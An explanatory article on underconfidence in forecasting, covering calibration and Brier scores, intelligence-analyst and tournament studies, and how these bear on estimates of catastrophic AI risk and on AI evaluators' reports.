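# Underconfidence in assessing the risks of advanced AI

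## What underconfidence is and how it is measured

Underconfidence means reporting more uncertainty than one's evidence warrants. A weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain on days when it nearly always rains is underconfident. Psychologists have more often found the opposite error, overconfidence. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices judged images of white blood cells. Almost half of their first answers were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, though they were right only about 70% of the time.

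Critics have accused the people who assess the risks of advanced AI of both overconfidence and underconfidence. The charge of underconfidence is harder to check. Critics use the word for several different faults, and there are no past cases of the most important event, a catastrophe that humanity does not survive or recover from, against which to score anyone's assessments.

### The people who assess AI risk

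In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, held a tournament in which 169 people estimated the probabilities of long-term threats to humanity (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). They included specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and superforecasters, who have a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The institute also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whose latest answers appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

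Evaluators study AI models and how companies handle them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the research organisation METR assessed the risk of misalignment in AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment.

The companies themselves decide what safeguards a model needs. Several use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's own Claude models for misalignment, ability to automate AI research, and usefulness to someone making biological or chemical weapons.

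Whether someone is underconfident depends on their evidence, and people assessing the risks of advanced AI don't all have the same evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report. The doubt appropriate for an outside reviewer with one document may be excessive for an employee who can inspect the model.

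### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

*Underconfidence*, an entry in the glossary of the online community LessWrong, defines the term as being more uncertain than is justified by one's priors (the probabilities one held before seeing the evidence) and the evidence one knows of. Sometimes anyone can apply this definition directly. A person who knows that a bag holds nine red balls and one blue, but puts the chance of drawing red at 60%, is underconfident, and we can tell without drawing a ball. In politics or technology, no one can calculate the justified probability this way, so researchers compare many forecasts by the same person or group with what happened.

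The first measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if events given a 20% probability happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Underconfidence means that, across many forecasts, the probabilities are not extreme enough, so events happen more often than stated when the forecaster thinks them likely and less often than stated when the forecaster thinks them unlikely.

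Discrimination, a separate skill from calibration, is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster who gives 40% to everything that later happens and 10% to everything that does not has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Calibration can be perfect without any discrimination, as when a forecaster knows only that it rains on 30% of days and says 30% every day. Meteorologists also use the term sharpness, which CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, defines as the tendency to predict extreme values. A forecast that lacks sharpness is not necessarily underconfident, since 50% is the right probability for a fair coin landing heads.

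The blood-cell experiment used an image classifier that discriminated well but hedged too much. It was right about 94% of the time but gave cautious probabilities because its training labels came from human judgments. One group of novices saw these probabilities and then hedged more when they worked alone. The group's calibration error fell by about a third. Its ability to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones did not improve detectably more than that of the other groups, so people can apparently learn to hedge better without learning much about the subject.

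The usual overall measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some researchers, including Merkle and Hartman (2018) in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) Statisticians call the score proper because forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe.

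Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 statements, and 85 of them prove true. On each true statement the gap is 0.3, and on each false one it is 0.7. The Brier score is

0.85 × 0.3² + 0.15 × 0.7² = 0.0765 + 0.0735 = 0.150.

Had the forecaster said 85% each time, it would have been

0.85 × 0.15² + 0.15 × 0.85² = 0.0191 + 0.1084 = 0.1275.

The difference, 0.0225, is 0.15², the square of the gap between 70% and 85%. In general, if a forecaster gives probability p to events that happen with frequency q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term is the unpredictability that remains for anyone who cannot tell the events apart, and the second is the forecaster's miscalibration. Because the gap is squared, mild underconfidence adds little to the score, and half the gap would have added a quarter as much.

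When forecasts use many probability levels, the score has three parts instead of two: the variability of the outcomes, minus discrimination, plus miscalibration. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) calculated these parts for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts and got 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

A squared gap has no sign, so 0.016 by itself could come from overconfidence or underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes therefore also computed a signed index. For forecasts above 50%, they subtracted the observed frequency from the stated probability, and for forecasts below 50%, they did the reverse. The index is the average of these differences, and a negative value means underconfidence. The forecaster with the 100 statements would get 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15. The Canadian analysts got −0.076. Overconfidence on some questions can still cancel out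 underconfidence on others in this average. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting the average absolute gap into an overconfident part and an underconfident part and estimating each separately.

The definition is hard to apply to these records because the forecaster who said 70% did not yet have the tally of 85, so it is unclear in what sense the evidence warranted 85%. Mandel and Barnes answer that underconfident analysts discriminate better than they think they can, so their knowledge was good enough to support stronger statements. Misjudging this may be excusable in a first set of forecasts, but it is less so once the forecaster has seen the score.

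### Three complaints under one name

People who call assessments of AI risk underconfident may mean that the probabilities are too close to the middle, that the probability of catastrophe is too low, or that the assessor will not state a conclusion.

Only the complaint about the middle matches the definition. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* gives a good example from a question that could resolve "no" only if the Syrian conflict stopped suddenly and the people it had displaced went home. Some forecasters gave "yes" 85% or 91%. They probably felt they were agreeing strongly, but they were giving about one chance in ten to something next to impossible. The post suggests that warnings against overconfidence may have made them reluctant to give extreme numbers.

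As that example shows, an underconfident forecaster overstates the risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is the unlikely outcome, because hedging on a near-certainty raises the probability given to its opposite. This point causes most of the confusion about AI. When Mandel and Barnes tried correcting the Canadian analysts' forecasts for underconfidence, they raised forecasts of 75% to 90%, but they lowered forecasts of 25% to 10% and forecasts of 10% to zero. One of the original forecasts gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and the correction reduces that to zero.

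Saying that a stated risk is too low is therefore different from saying that the assessor is underconfident, and it often implies overconfidence instead. The table compares four hypothetical assessors of the same kind of catastrophe.

| Probability the evidence supports | Probability the assessor states | Error | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Underconfidence | Too high |
| 20% | 5% | Overconfidence | Too low |
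| 60% | 90% | Overconfidence | Too high |
| 90% | 60% | Underconfidence | Too low |

Underconfidence lowers the stated risk only when catastrophe is more likely than not, and few published estimates put it that high. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that group forecasts of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten, and gives AI a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. That is a broader event than extinction, but someone who held this view would presumably find the superforecasters' 0.38% far too low. If the superforecasters were wrong in this way, they were overconfident, because they were more than 99% sure that AI would not wipe out humanity. Calling them underconfident in the strict sense would mean that they should have been even surer.

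All this uses 50% as the reference point, which is natural for a yes-or-no question. Statisticians who correct hedged forecasts by extremizing them (moving them further from the reference point) sometimes use a base rate instead. The choice makes a large difference for rare events.

Some assessors refuse to commit to an estimate. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, calls this the reflexive hedge, a way "to avoid being wrong without having to commit to being right". That describes some refusals, but not that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for theirs at length. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or by deriving it from a trusted theory, and that neither is available for extinction by AI. By contrast, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large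 ones. Without such a basis, Narayanan and Kapoor say, a number is a guess, and governments should not impose burdens on people because of it.

Refusing to give any probability is underconfident if the evidence about AI narrows the range of reasonable probabilities, because the refusal discards that information. If the evidence does not narrow the range, a precise number would be the error. Either way, nobody can compute a calibration score for a refusal, because it contains no probability to compare with the outcome. A refusal also does not shift the perceived risk in a predictable direction. One minister who hears "nobody can say" will take it to mean fifty-fifty, which is an enormous probability for human extinction, and another will take it to mean that there is nothing to worry about.

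### Directional error, vague wording and precaution

A directional error is being wrong in one consistent direction, such as expecting AI progress to be slower than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, three standard tests of AI models. This alone does not make them underconfident, because a forecaster can make the same error whether they are certain that progress will be slow or only inclined to think so.

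A single batch of forecasts may not distinguish the two errors. Imagine that the 100 statements in the worked example all predicted that AI would reach some milestone by some date. The forecaster said 70%, and 85 of the milestones arrived. Perhaps the forecaster hedged too much. Perhaps the forecaster leaned towards slow progress. The blood-cell researchers have a model that separates these possibilities, in which

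log odds of the event = α × (log odds of the stated probability) + β.

The odds are p divided by (1 − p), and the log odds are their logarithm. An α above 1 means that the forecasts are not extreme enough, and a β above zero means that they are too low across the whole range. Both α = 2.05 with β = 0 and α = 1 with β = 0.89 fit the batch at 70% perfectly.

The milestones to which the same forecaster gave 30% can distinguish the two errors. If the forecaster was underconfident, only about 15% of those milestones will have arrived. If the forecaster consistently expected slower progress than occurred, about 51% will have. Correcting for underconfidence would lower the 30% forecasts, while correcting for the directional error would raise them.

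Underconfidence can also occur without directional error. A simple check for direction, which Merkle and Hartman call calibration-in-the-large, compares the average forecast with the share of events that happened. For the Canadian analysts, the squared difference was 0.000036, almost zero, although their signed index shows that they hedged. Their forecasts were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

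Vague wording is a fault in how an estimate is expressed, and it makes the estimate hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls severe misalignment of a kind the company has not detected "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A year earlier, Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a related risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". One reader may take that phrase to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, and no later event could show that either had misread it. Mandel and Barnes had a milder form of this problem and excluded about 16% of the analysts' forecasts from their main results because words like "could" and "might" were too imprecise to turn into numbers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who writes about AI risk, complains more generally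 that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

A reader can tell vagueness from underconfidence by asking the writer for a number. If the evidence supports 1% and the writer of "not fully negligible" had 1% in mind, the judgment was sound and only the wording was poor. If the writer instead had 10% in mind, the judgment was underconfident, and clearer wording would have revealed the error without fixing it.

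Deliberate precaution concerns what people do. A family that insures its house against fire is not predicting a fire, and a company may put strong safeguards on a model that it thinks is probably harmless. One can test for precaution by keeping the evidence the same and changing how much harm a mistake would do. The choice of safeguards may reasonably change, but the probability estimate should not. An assessor who, on the same evidence, reports 10% when the stakes are high and 2% when they are low has let precaution affect the estimate.

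Evaluators sometimes give two verdicts that look like hedging but answer different questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still small, so the two verdicts are consistent and neither weakens the other.

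### What one event can show

If a forecaster gives 70% to a single event and the event happens, that is only weak evidence that the forecaster should have said 85%. The outcome was 0.85/0.70, or 1.21, times as likely if 85% was right, so someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible would now see a 55% chance that 85% was the right one. If the event had not happened, that would not settle the question either, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% sees three such failures in every ten forecasts.

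Evidence of underconfidence builds slowly. Even if 17 of 20 such events happen, the same 85% rate, luck is still a plausible explanation, because a forecaster whose 70% was exactly right would see a result at least that high about one time in nine. With 85 out of 100, the chance drops below one in a thousand. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* similarly reports that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments. These calculations assume that the events are independent, but events in AI forecasts often are not. One unexpectedly good model can settle a dozen predictions on the same day, so a hundred questions may provide only as much information as ten independent ones.

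Underconfidence about small probabilities takes an impractical number of forecasts to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always states the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score, because the extra caution worsens the score by only a third of a millionth of a point per question on average. This figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel and roughly a hundred thousand would be enough. But about a thousand of those would have to concern events with a chance below 1%, and nobody has such a record on anything that resembles AI catastrophe. A forecaster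 can therefore have an excellent score and still be underconfident about unlikely disasters.

Underconfidence is hardest to measure for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If it happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, that outcome is consistent with both high and low estimates. If the tournament's median estimates of extinction risk by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, are each spread evenly over the years, a year without extinction shifts the odds between them by roughly one part in three thousand.

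*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a more general version of this argument. Another year without disaster fits a theory that predicts eventual catastrophe about as well as one that predicts safety, so even an ideal reasoner ends up close to its prior. One commenter objected with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever struck, whose inhabitants see a Moon-sized body approaching. Despite having no precedent, they know enough physics to be nearly certain of the result. The commenter asked why knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics should not do the same for AI. The reply was that the inhabitants agree on the mechanism, whereas people who argue about AI do not, and so may interpret the same news in opposite ways.

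The commenter is right that a lack of precedent does not by itself make a probability arbitrary, and the essay concedes this. The reply establishes only that, while the mechanism is in dispute, years without a catastrophe cannot show which side is miscalibrated. The essay proposes that both sides agree beforehand on precursors, earlier events that they accept as signs of danger or safety. These would happen or fail to happen early enough for someone to score the forecasts.

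Writers disagree about how far a forecaster's accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to the question of AI doom. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is meaningful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events and roughly 17% of them have happened, whereas a probability of AI doom has no comparable record behind it. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the rejoinder that every event is unique in some way, and that it all depends on the class of events one compares it with. No two ceasefires are exactly alike, but forecasters still build a record on ceasefires.

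For AI, the closest thing to a test of this question is the 2022 tournament itself. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on them. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well, although their median estimates of the risk of extinction by AI differed by a factor of eight. A large difference in accuracy would have been some reason to prefer one group's extinction estimate to the other's.

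## Whether careful forecasters hedge too much: evidence from intelligence and forecasting tournaments

The clearest case of professionals hedging too much is a group of 15 Canadian intelligence analysts. They worked in the Middle East and Africa Division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which assesses foreign affairs for senior officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, they attached numbers from 0 to 10 to the forecasts in their internal reports, where 9 meant a 90% chance. The versions sent to the rest of government left the numbers out.

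Mandel and Barnes had two experts from outside the division judge the outcomes, and excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they had no clear outcome. This may have made the analysts look more accurate, since forecasts too vague to score are probably weak, but the effect seems small. When Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous cases as partial outcomes, the Brier score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.090.

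The analysts were very good at predicting outcomes, putting 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%. Always answering yes or always answering no would have been right at most about 60% of the time. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Their signed index of −0.076 means they were about 86% sure on average and right 94% of the time.

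Mandel and Barnes attribute this gap to a professional norm of saying something useful while avoiding overstatement. The analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, whereas they would have given many near 50% if they had only wanted to play safe. They indicated whether an event was likely or unlikely but understated how sure they could be.

The analysts also hedged more on forecasts that experts rated as harder (a median index of −0.106, against −0.044 for easier ones) and on those that mattered more to policy (−0.071, against −0.044 for those that mattered less). Importance still had an effect after Mandel and Barnes allowed for difficulty, as one would expect if precaution had influenced the estimates, but the two factors together explained only about an eighth of the variation. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those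 that wouldn't, but they hedged about as much.

Mandel and Barnes nevertheless think that overconfidence usually does more harm in intelligence work. They say that underconfident forecasts are less informative to a minister than they could be but reflect good judgment, while overconfident ones are wrong more often than the forecaster expects. The Brier score penalises both errors equally, so their claim is about the decisions that follow from forecasts, which they did not measure. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman notes, however, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that underconfidence can discourage leaders from taking good opportunities.

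### Officials who were sure and wrong

Friedman's own data show severe overconfidence. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States made 63,130 judgments about whether statements were true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

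The officials had relevant knowledge, and on the whole they gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Sixty-eight percent of them got a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything, and Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved by expressing less certainty on every question. The pattern appeared in all nineteen groups that took the survey. It also appeared when officials used words instead of numbers, as statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. They were even more overconfident on questions about the future, although this may be because those questions were harder.

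Friedman also tested a remedy by showing a random selection of the officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of the results. They spent about two minutes on it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen the text. Their estimates were on average 23 points away from 50%, instead of 28, and this extra caution accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement. Like the novices in the blood-cell experiment, they learned to hedge but gained little knowledge of the subject. Their average score was still worse than 0.25. The same text would probably have worsened the scores of the Canadian analysts, who were already too cautious.

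Part of the officials' error came from a tendency to believe whichever statement they were given. Friedman gave some of them a statement and others its reverse, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%.

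### Volunteers in a forecasting tournament

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project came much closer to perfect calibration. The project was a research team's entry in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran to improve geopolitical forecasting. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. On average the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the answer they thought most likely, and were right 63.3% of the time.

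Most of the overconfidence was at the top of the scale. Events the volunteers gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time, and events they called certain happened only 84% of the time. Their certain forecasts were least reliable soon after a question opened, when they had the least information.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive an hour of training in probability or none. Among those who worked alone, training cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, and the benefit lasted all year. Teams helped mainly by making forecasts more accurate. Trained volunteers in teams were overconfident by 0.7 points. The training warned against excessive caution as well as overconfidence, but none of the four groups was underconfident on average.

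On average, the volunteers underestimated their own expertise relative to other participants, yet they were still slightly overconfident in their forecasts. In the second year, they had to say which fifth of the participants they belonged to in expertise on each question, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Accurate answers would have averaged 3, but theirs averaged 2.44. Modesty about one's expertise is therefore poor evidence that one's probabilities are too cautious.

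Moore and colleagues left out the superforecasters, whom the project had placed in a separate group. The study's results describe committed amateurs and do not show whether the most accurate forecasters hedge.

### US intelligence reports

A smaller study of American reports had mixed results. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports that several US intelligence agencies had agreed on. The reports expressed uncertainty in words, so five experienced analysts read them and inferred a probability for each event. Stastny and Lehner also posted the questions on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts bet points on the outcomes and the price served as a probability.

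| Probability band | Forecasts in reports | Share that happened | Forecasts in market | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

The reports were underconfident in the 20–40% band, where only one of 29 events happened, and overconfident in the 60–80% band, where only eight of 24 did. If we take the middle of each band as the forecast, the Canadian study's signed index is about +0.05, which suggests slight overconfidence. But the index does not measure the reports' main fault, which was that they overestimated how likely events were. They implied an average probability of about 43%, but only 18% of the events happened, and raising or lowering everyone's confidence would not have fixed that.

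Much of this error may not come from the reports themselves. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports differed by 50 percentage points or more. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found that these inferences also correlated with the readers' own opinions (0.52). The reports looked more accurate when their readers were better forecasters. Mandel concludes that the study mostly measured the five readers.

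The market prices were also too high, averaging about 35% for the same events, even though they did not depend on anyone's reading of a report. Friedman's officials tended to err in the same direction. In both cases, people expected too many of the things they were asked about to be true or to happen, which a single measure of confidence would not have shown.

### Hard questions, easy questions and random error

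Differences in question difficulty account for some of the disagreement among these studies. People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) discusses this effect in quizzes where each question has two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. On these quizzes, overconfidence typically changes to underconfidence when people get about 75% of the answers right.

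The results fit this pattern. The Canadian analysts were right 94% of the time and underconfident, while the Good Judgment volunteers were right 63% of the time and slightly overconfident. The tournament's organisers had avoided easy questions, including those where they thought the chance of the event was below 10% or above 90%. Friedman's questions were even harder for the people who answered them, since most would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

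The hard–easy effect is partly arithmetic. In a two-answer quiz, confidence can only range from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. A person who is right 94% of the time can therefore be overconfident by at most 6 points but underconfident by up to 44, while a person who is right half the time cannot be underconfident at all.

Luck can also produce the hard–easy effect. Suppose two perfectly calibrated people are each 75% sure of their answers, and so would each be right 75% of the time in the long run. On a short quiz, one gets 80% and the other gets 70%. The first appears to have found the quiz easy and been underconfident by 5 points, and the second to have found it hard and been overconfident by 5 points. When Juslin and colleagues reviewed the quiz studies and corrected for this kind of luck and for the limits of the scale, the effect nearly disappeared.

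They also found that, even apart from differences in difficulty, questions that represent a subject fairly give different results from questions a researcher has picked out. The picked questions may include an unusual number with surprising answers, and a rule of thumb that works well across the whole subject can fail on them. This could explain some of the overconfidence in Friedman's surveys, although he used more than 250 questions and found the same pattern in almost every subset.

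The Canadian analysts hedged more on harder questions, the reverse of the usual pattern, and Mandel and Barnes take this as evidence that the analysts did not hedge just because their questions were easy. This argument is only partly convincing. The "harder" forecasts were harder by the division's standards, but the whole set was easy by laboratory standards. Even on the harder forecasts, the analysts scored 0.913 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ease may therefore help explain why the analysts were underconfident overall, though it cannot explain why they hedged more on the harder questions.

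Random error in stated probabilities can make the same people look too cautious or too confident, depending on the method of analysis. Psychologists once had findings of both kinds, which seemed to contradict each other. In some experiments they calculated the correct probability for each problem, compared it with what people said, and found people too cautious. In others they grouped answers by stated probability, checked how often those answers were right, and found people too confident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method. They then reproduced both with a model in which people's private judgments are sound but their stated probabilities contain random error.

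For example, a forecaster might judge the evidence perfectly but sometimes report a probability one step too high or too low. The evidence might support a probability of 90% for each of 100 statements and 70% for each of another 100.

| | Says 90% | Says 70% | Says 50% | Average stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements that deserve 90% | 75 | 25 | 0 | 85% |
| 100 statements that deserve 70% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 70% |

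The forecaster looks underconfident in the top row but overconfident in the "Says 90%" column. Statements in the top row deserve 90% but receive 85% on average. Of the 100 statements in the "Says 90%" column, 75 deserve 90% and 25 deserve 70%, so about 85 will turn out to be true.

People who use a forecast need to know how often such forecasts come true more than how the forecast compares with the evidence behind it. A minister who hears "90%", for example, doesn't know what probability the evidence supported. A blog post about the research, also called *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2015), applies this to a person's own beliefs. Our most confident beliefs probably result from a mixture of good evidence and error, so on average we should be a little less sure of them.

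Random error does not explain all overconfidence. In a follow-up that included a new experiment, Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) calculated how much apparent overconfidence random error alone would produce, and found clearly more than that.

The intelligence and tournament studies all grouped forecasts by their stated probability, so random error will usually have made the most confident forecasts look too confident. It could have had the opposite effect on the Canadian data, because when an event is practically certain, an error can only make the forecast too low. Some of the analysts' underconfidence may have come from such errors. But there is no obvious reason why random errors should be larger on important questions, so a norm of caution is still the better explanation for the extra hedging on those questions.

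### Review, accountability and who takes part

The Canadian forecasts were also produced more slowly than the survey answers. An analyst drafted each forecast, a manager reviewed it, and other experts and officials usually commented on the report. The officials Friedman surveyed answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting, and he describes the results as a measure of their intuitions. He suggests that analysts' organisations may restrain their natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it, which would reconcile his findings with those of Mandel and Barnes.

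Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability is the deeper cause. People who take part in academic studies know that researchers will pool their answers anonymously, whereas intelligence analysts must defend their judgments in person to sceptical managers and policymakers. In earlier experiments, people were less overconfident in predicting someone's personality when they expected to have to justify their predictions. However, Mandel and Barnes did not test this explanation on the Canadian analysts, and the only direct sign of it in their data is the effect of importance.

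What forecasters are held accountable for probably matters. The Good Judgment volunteers regularly saw their Brier scores and their place in a ranking, and the Brier score penalises needless caution. The Canadian analysts had no such scores. An analyst who gives an event a 90% chance will have to explain the forecast if the event doesn't happen, but if they say 75% and it does happen, nobody is likely to complain that the figure should have been 90%.

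Official review does not always lead to underconfidence. The reports that Stastny and Lehner studied gave the agreed views of analysts from several agencies on sensitive and important subjects, and they did not show the underconfidence seen in Canada. Friedman also describes an analysis by the political scientist Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal US assessments. The early judgments were quite overconfident, and the later ones were better. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts may have made this mistake more easily because they concentrated on a single hypothesis. Reviewers who share a mistaken hypothesis may do little to correct it.

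The people differed as well. Friedman tested nearly everyone in most of the classes he visited, including many officers who had never worked as analysts. The Good Judgment volunteers forecast in their free time and could skip questions. Mandel says the US prediction market probably also attracted analysts who like numbers and are good with them. The Canadian analysts could not freely choose their topics, but they wrote their own forecasts and may have left out claims they could not support, which forecasters answering someone else's questions cannot do.

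The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters, but they make it hard to argue that careful forecasters generally hedge too much. Underconfidence is well documented in one division of one agency, whose members were unusually accurate. Training, feedback and teamwork brought the tournament volunteers close to perfect calibration without making them underconfident.

### AI evaluators

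Like the Canadian analysts, AI evaluators work on difficult, important questions, write long reports for sceptical readers, and seldom see their judgments scored against outcomes. Outsiders sometimes review their reports in public, as METR did with Anthropic's. If importance and accountability lead people to hedge, we should expect some evaluators to hedge.

AI evaluators may differ from the Canadian analysts in the most important respect, which is discrimination, the ability to tell what will happen from what won't. The analysts' caution was excessive only because they discriminated so well. An evaluator who is equally cautious but cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one is not underconfident. A long run of correct reassurances would not prove that an evaluator has this ability, because as long as catastrophes are rare, someone who reports a low risk for every model will nearly always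 be right.

Evaluators employed by AI companies may also face a pressure that the Canadian analysts did not. A company that wants to release a model has reason to welcome a confident finding that the model is safe, so accountability to the company could make evaluators less cautious, even while accountability to outside reviewers makes them more cautious.

None of the studies described here included AI evaluators, so their results apply to evaluators only by analogy. To test directly whether evaluators hedge too much, a researcher would need their numerical probabilities for many claims that soon prove true or false. For example, evaluators could estimate the chance that outside testers will defeat a safeguard within three months, or that a company's next model will reach a capability threshold. Nobody could score a verbal verdict such as Anthropic's "very unlikely" this way. The AI specialists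 in the 2022 tournament did give numbers and dates, but they were forecasting events in the world, which is a different task from examining a model.

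## What forecasts of AI progress got wrong

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts between June and October, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 included four about AI results that both superforecasters and domain experts had thought unlikely. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

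| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuaLITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology cannot explain these figures. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both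 fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

Across all 38 questions, both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The median may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

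The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views about long-term risk deserve more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, including extinction, were all close to zero. The superforecasters' poor results on AI are therefore weak grounds for dismissing their low estimates of AI risk. Their accuracy across all 38 questions also gives little reason to trust those estimates, since few of the questions tested any knowledge of AI.

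### What kind of error this was

Many of these forecasts were of quantities, such as test scores, for which a forecaster gives a range. An underconfident forecaster gives too wide a range, so results fall near its middle more often than they should. The AI results showed the opposite pattern, falling near the top of the superforecasters' ranges or beyond them.

Correcting the superforecasters for underconfidence would have made their forecasts less accurate. For example, squaring the odds of each forecast moves it further from 50%. This lowers the 2.3% for Olympiad gold to about 0.06% and worsens the average Brier score for the four results from 0.82 to 0.96. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

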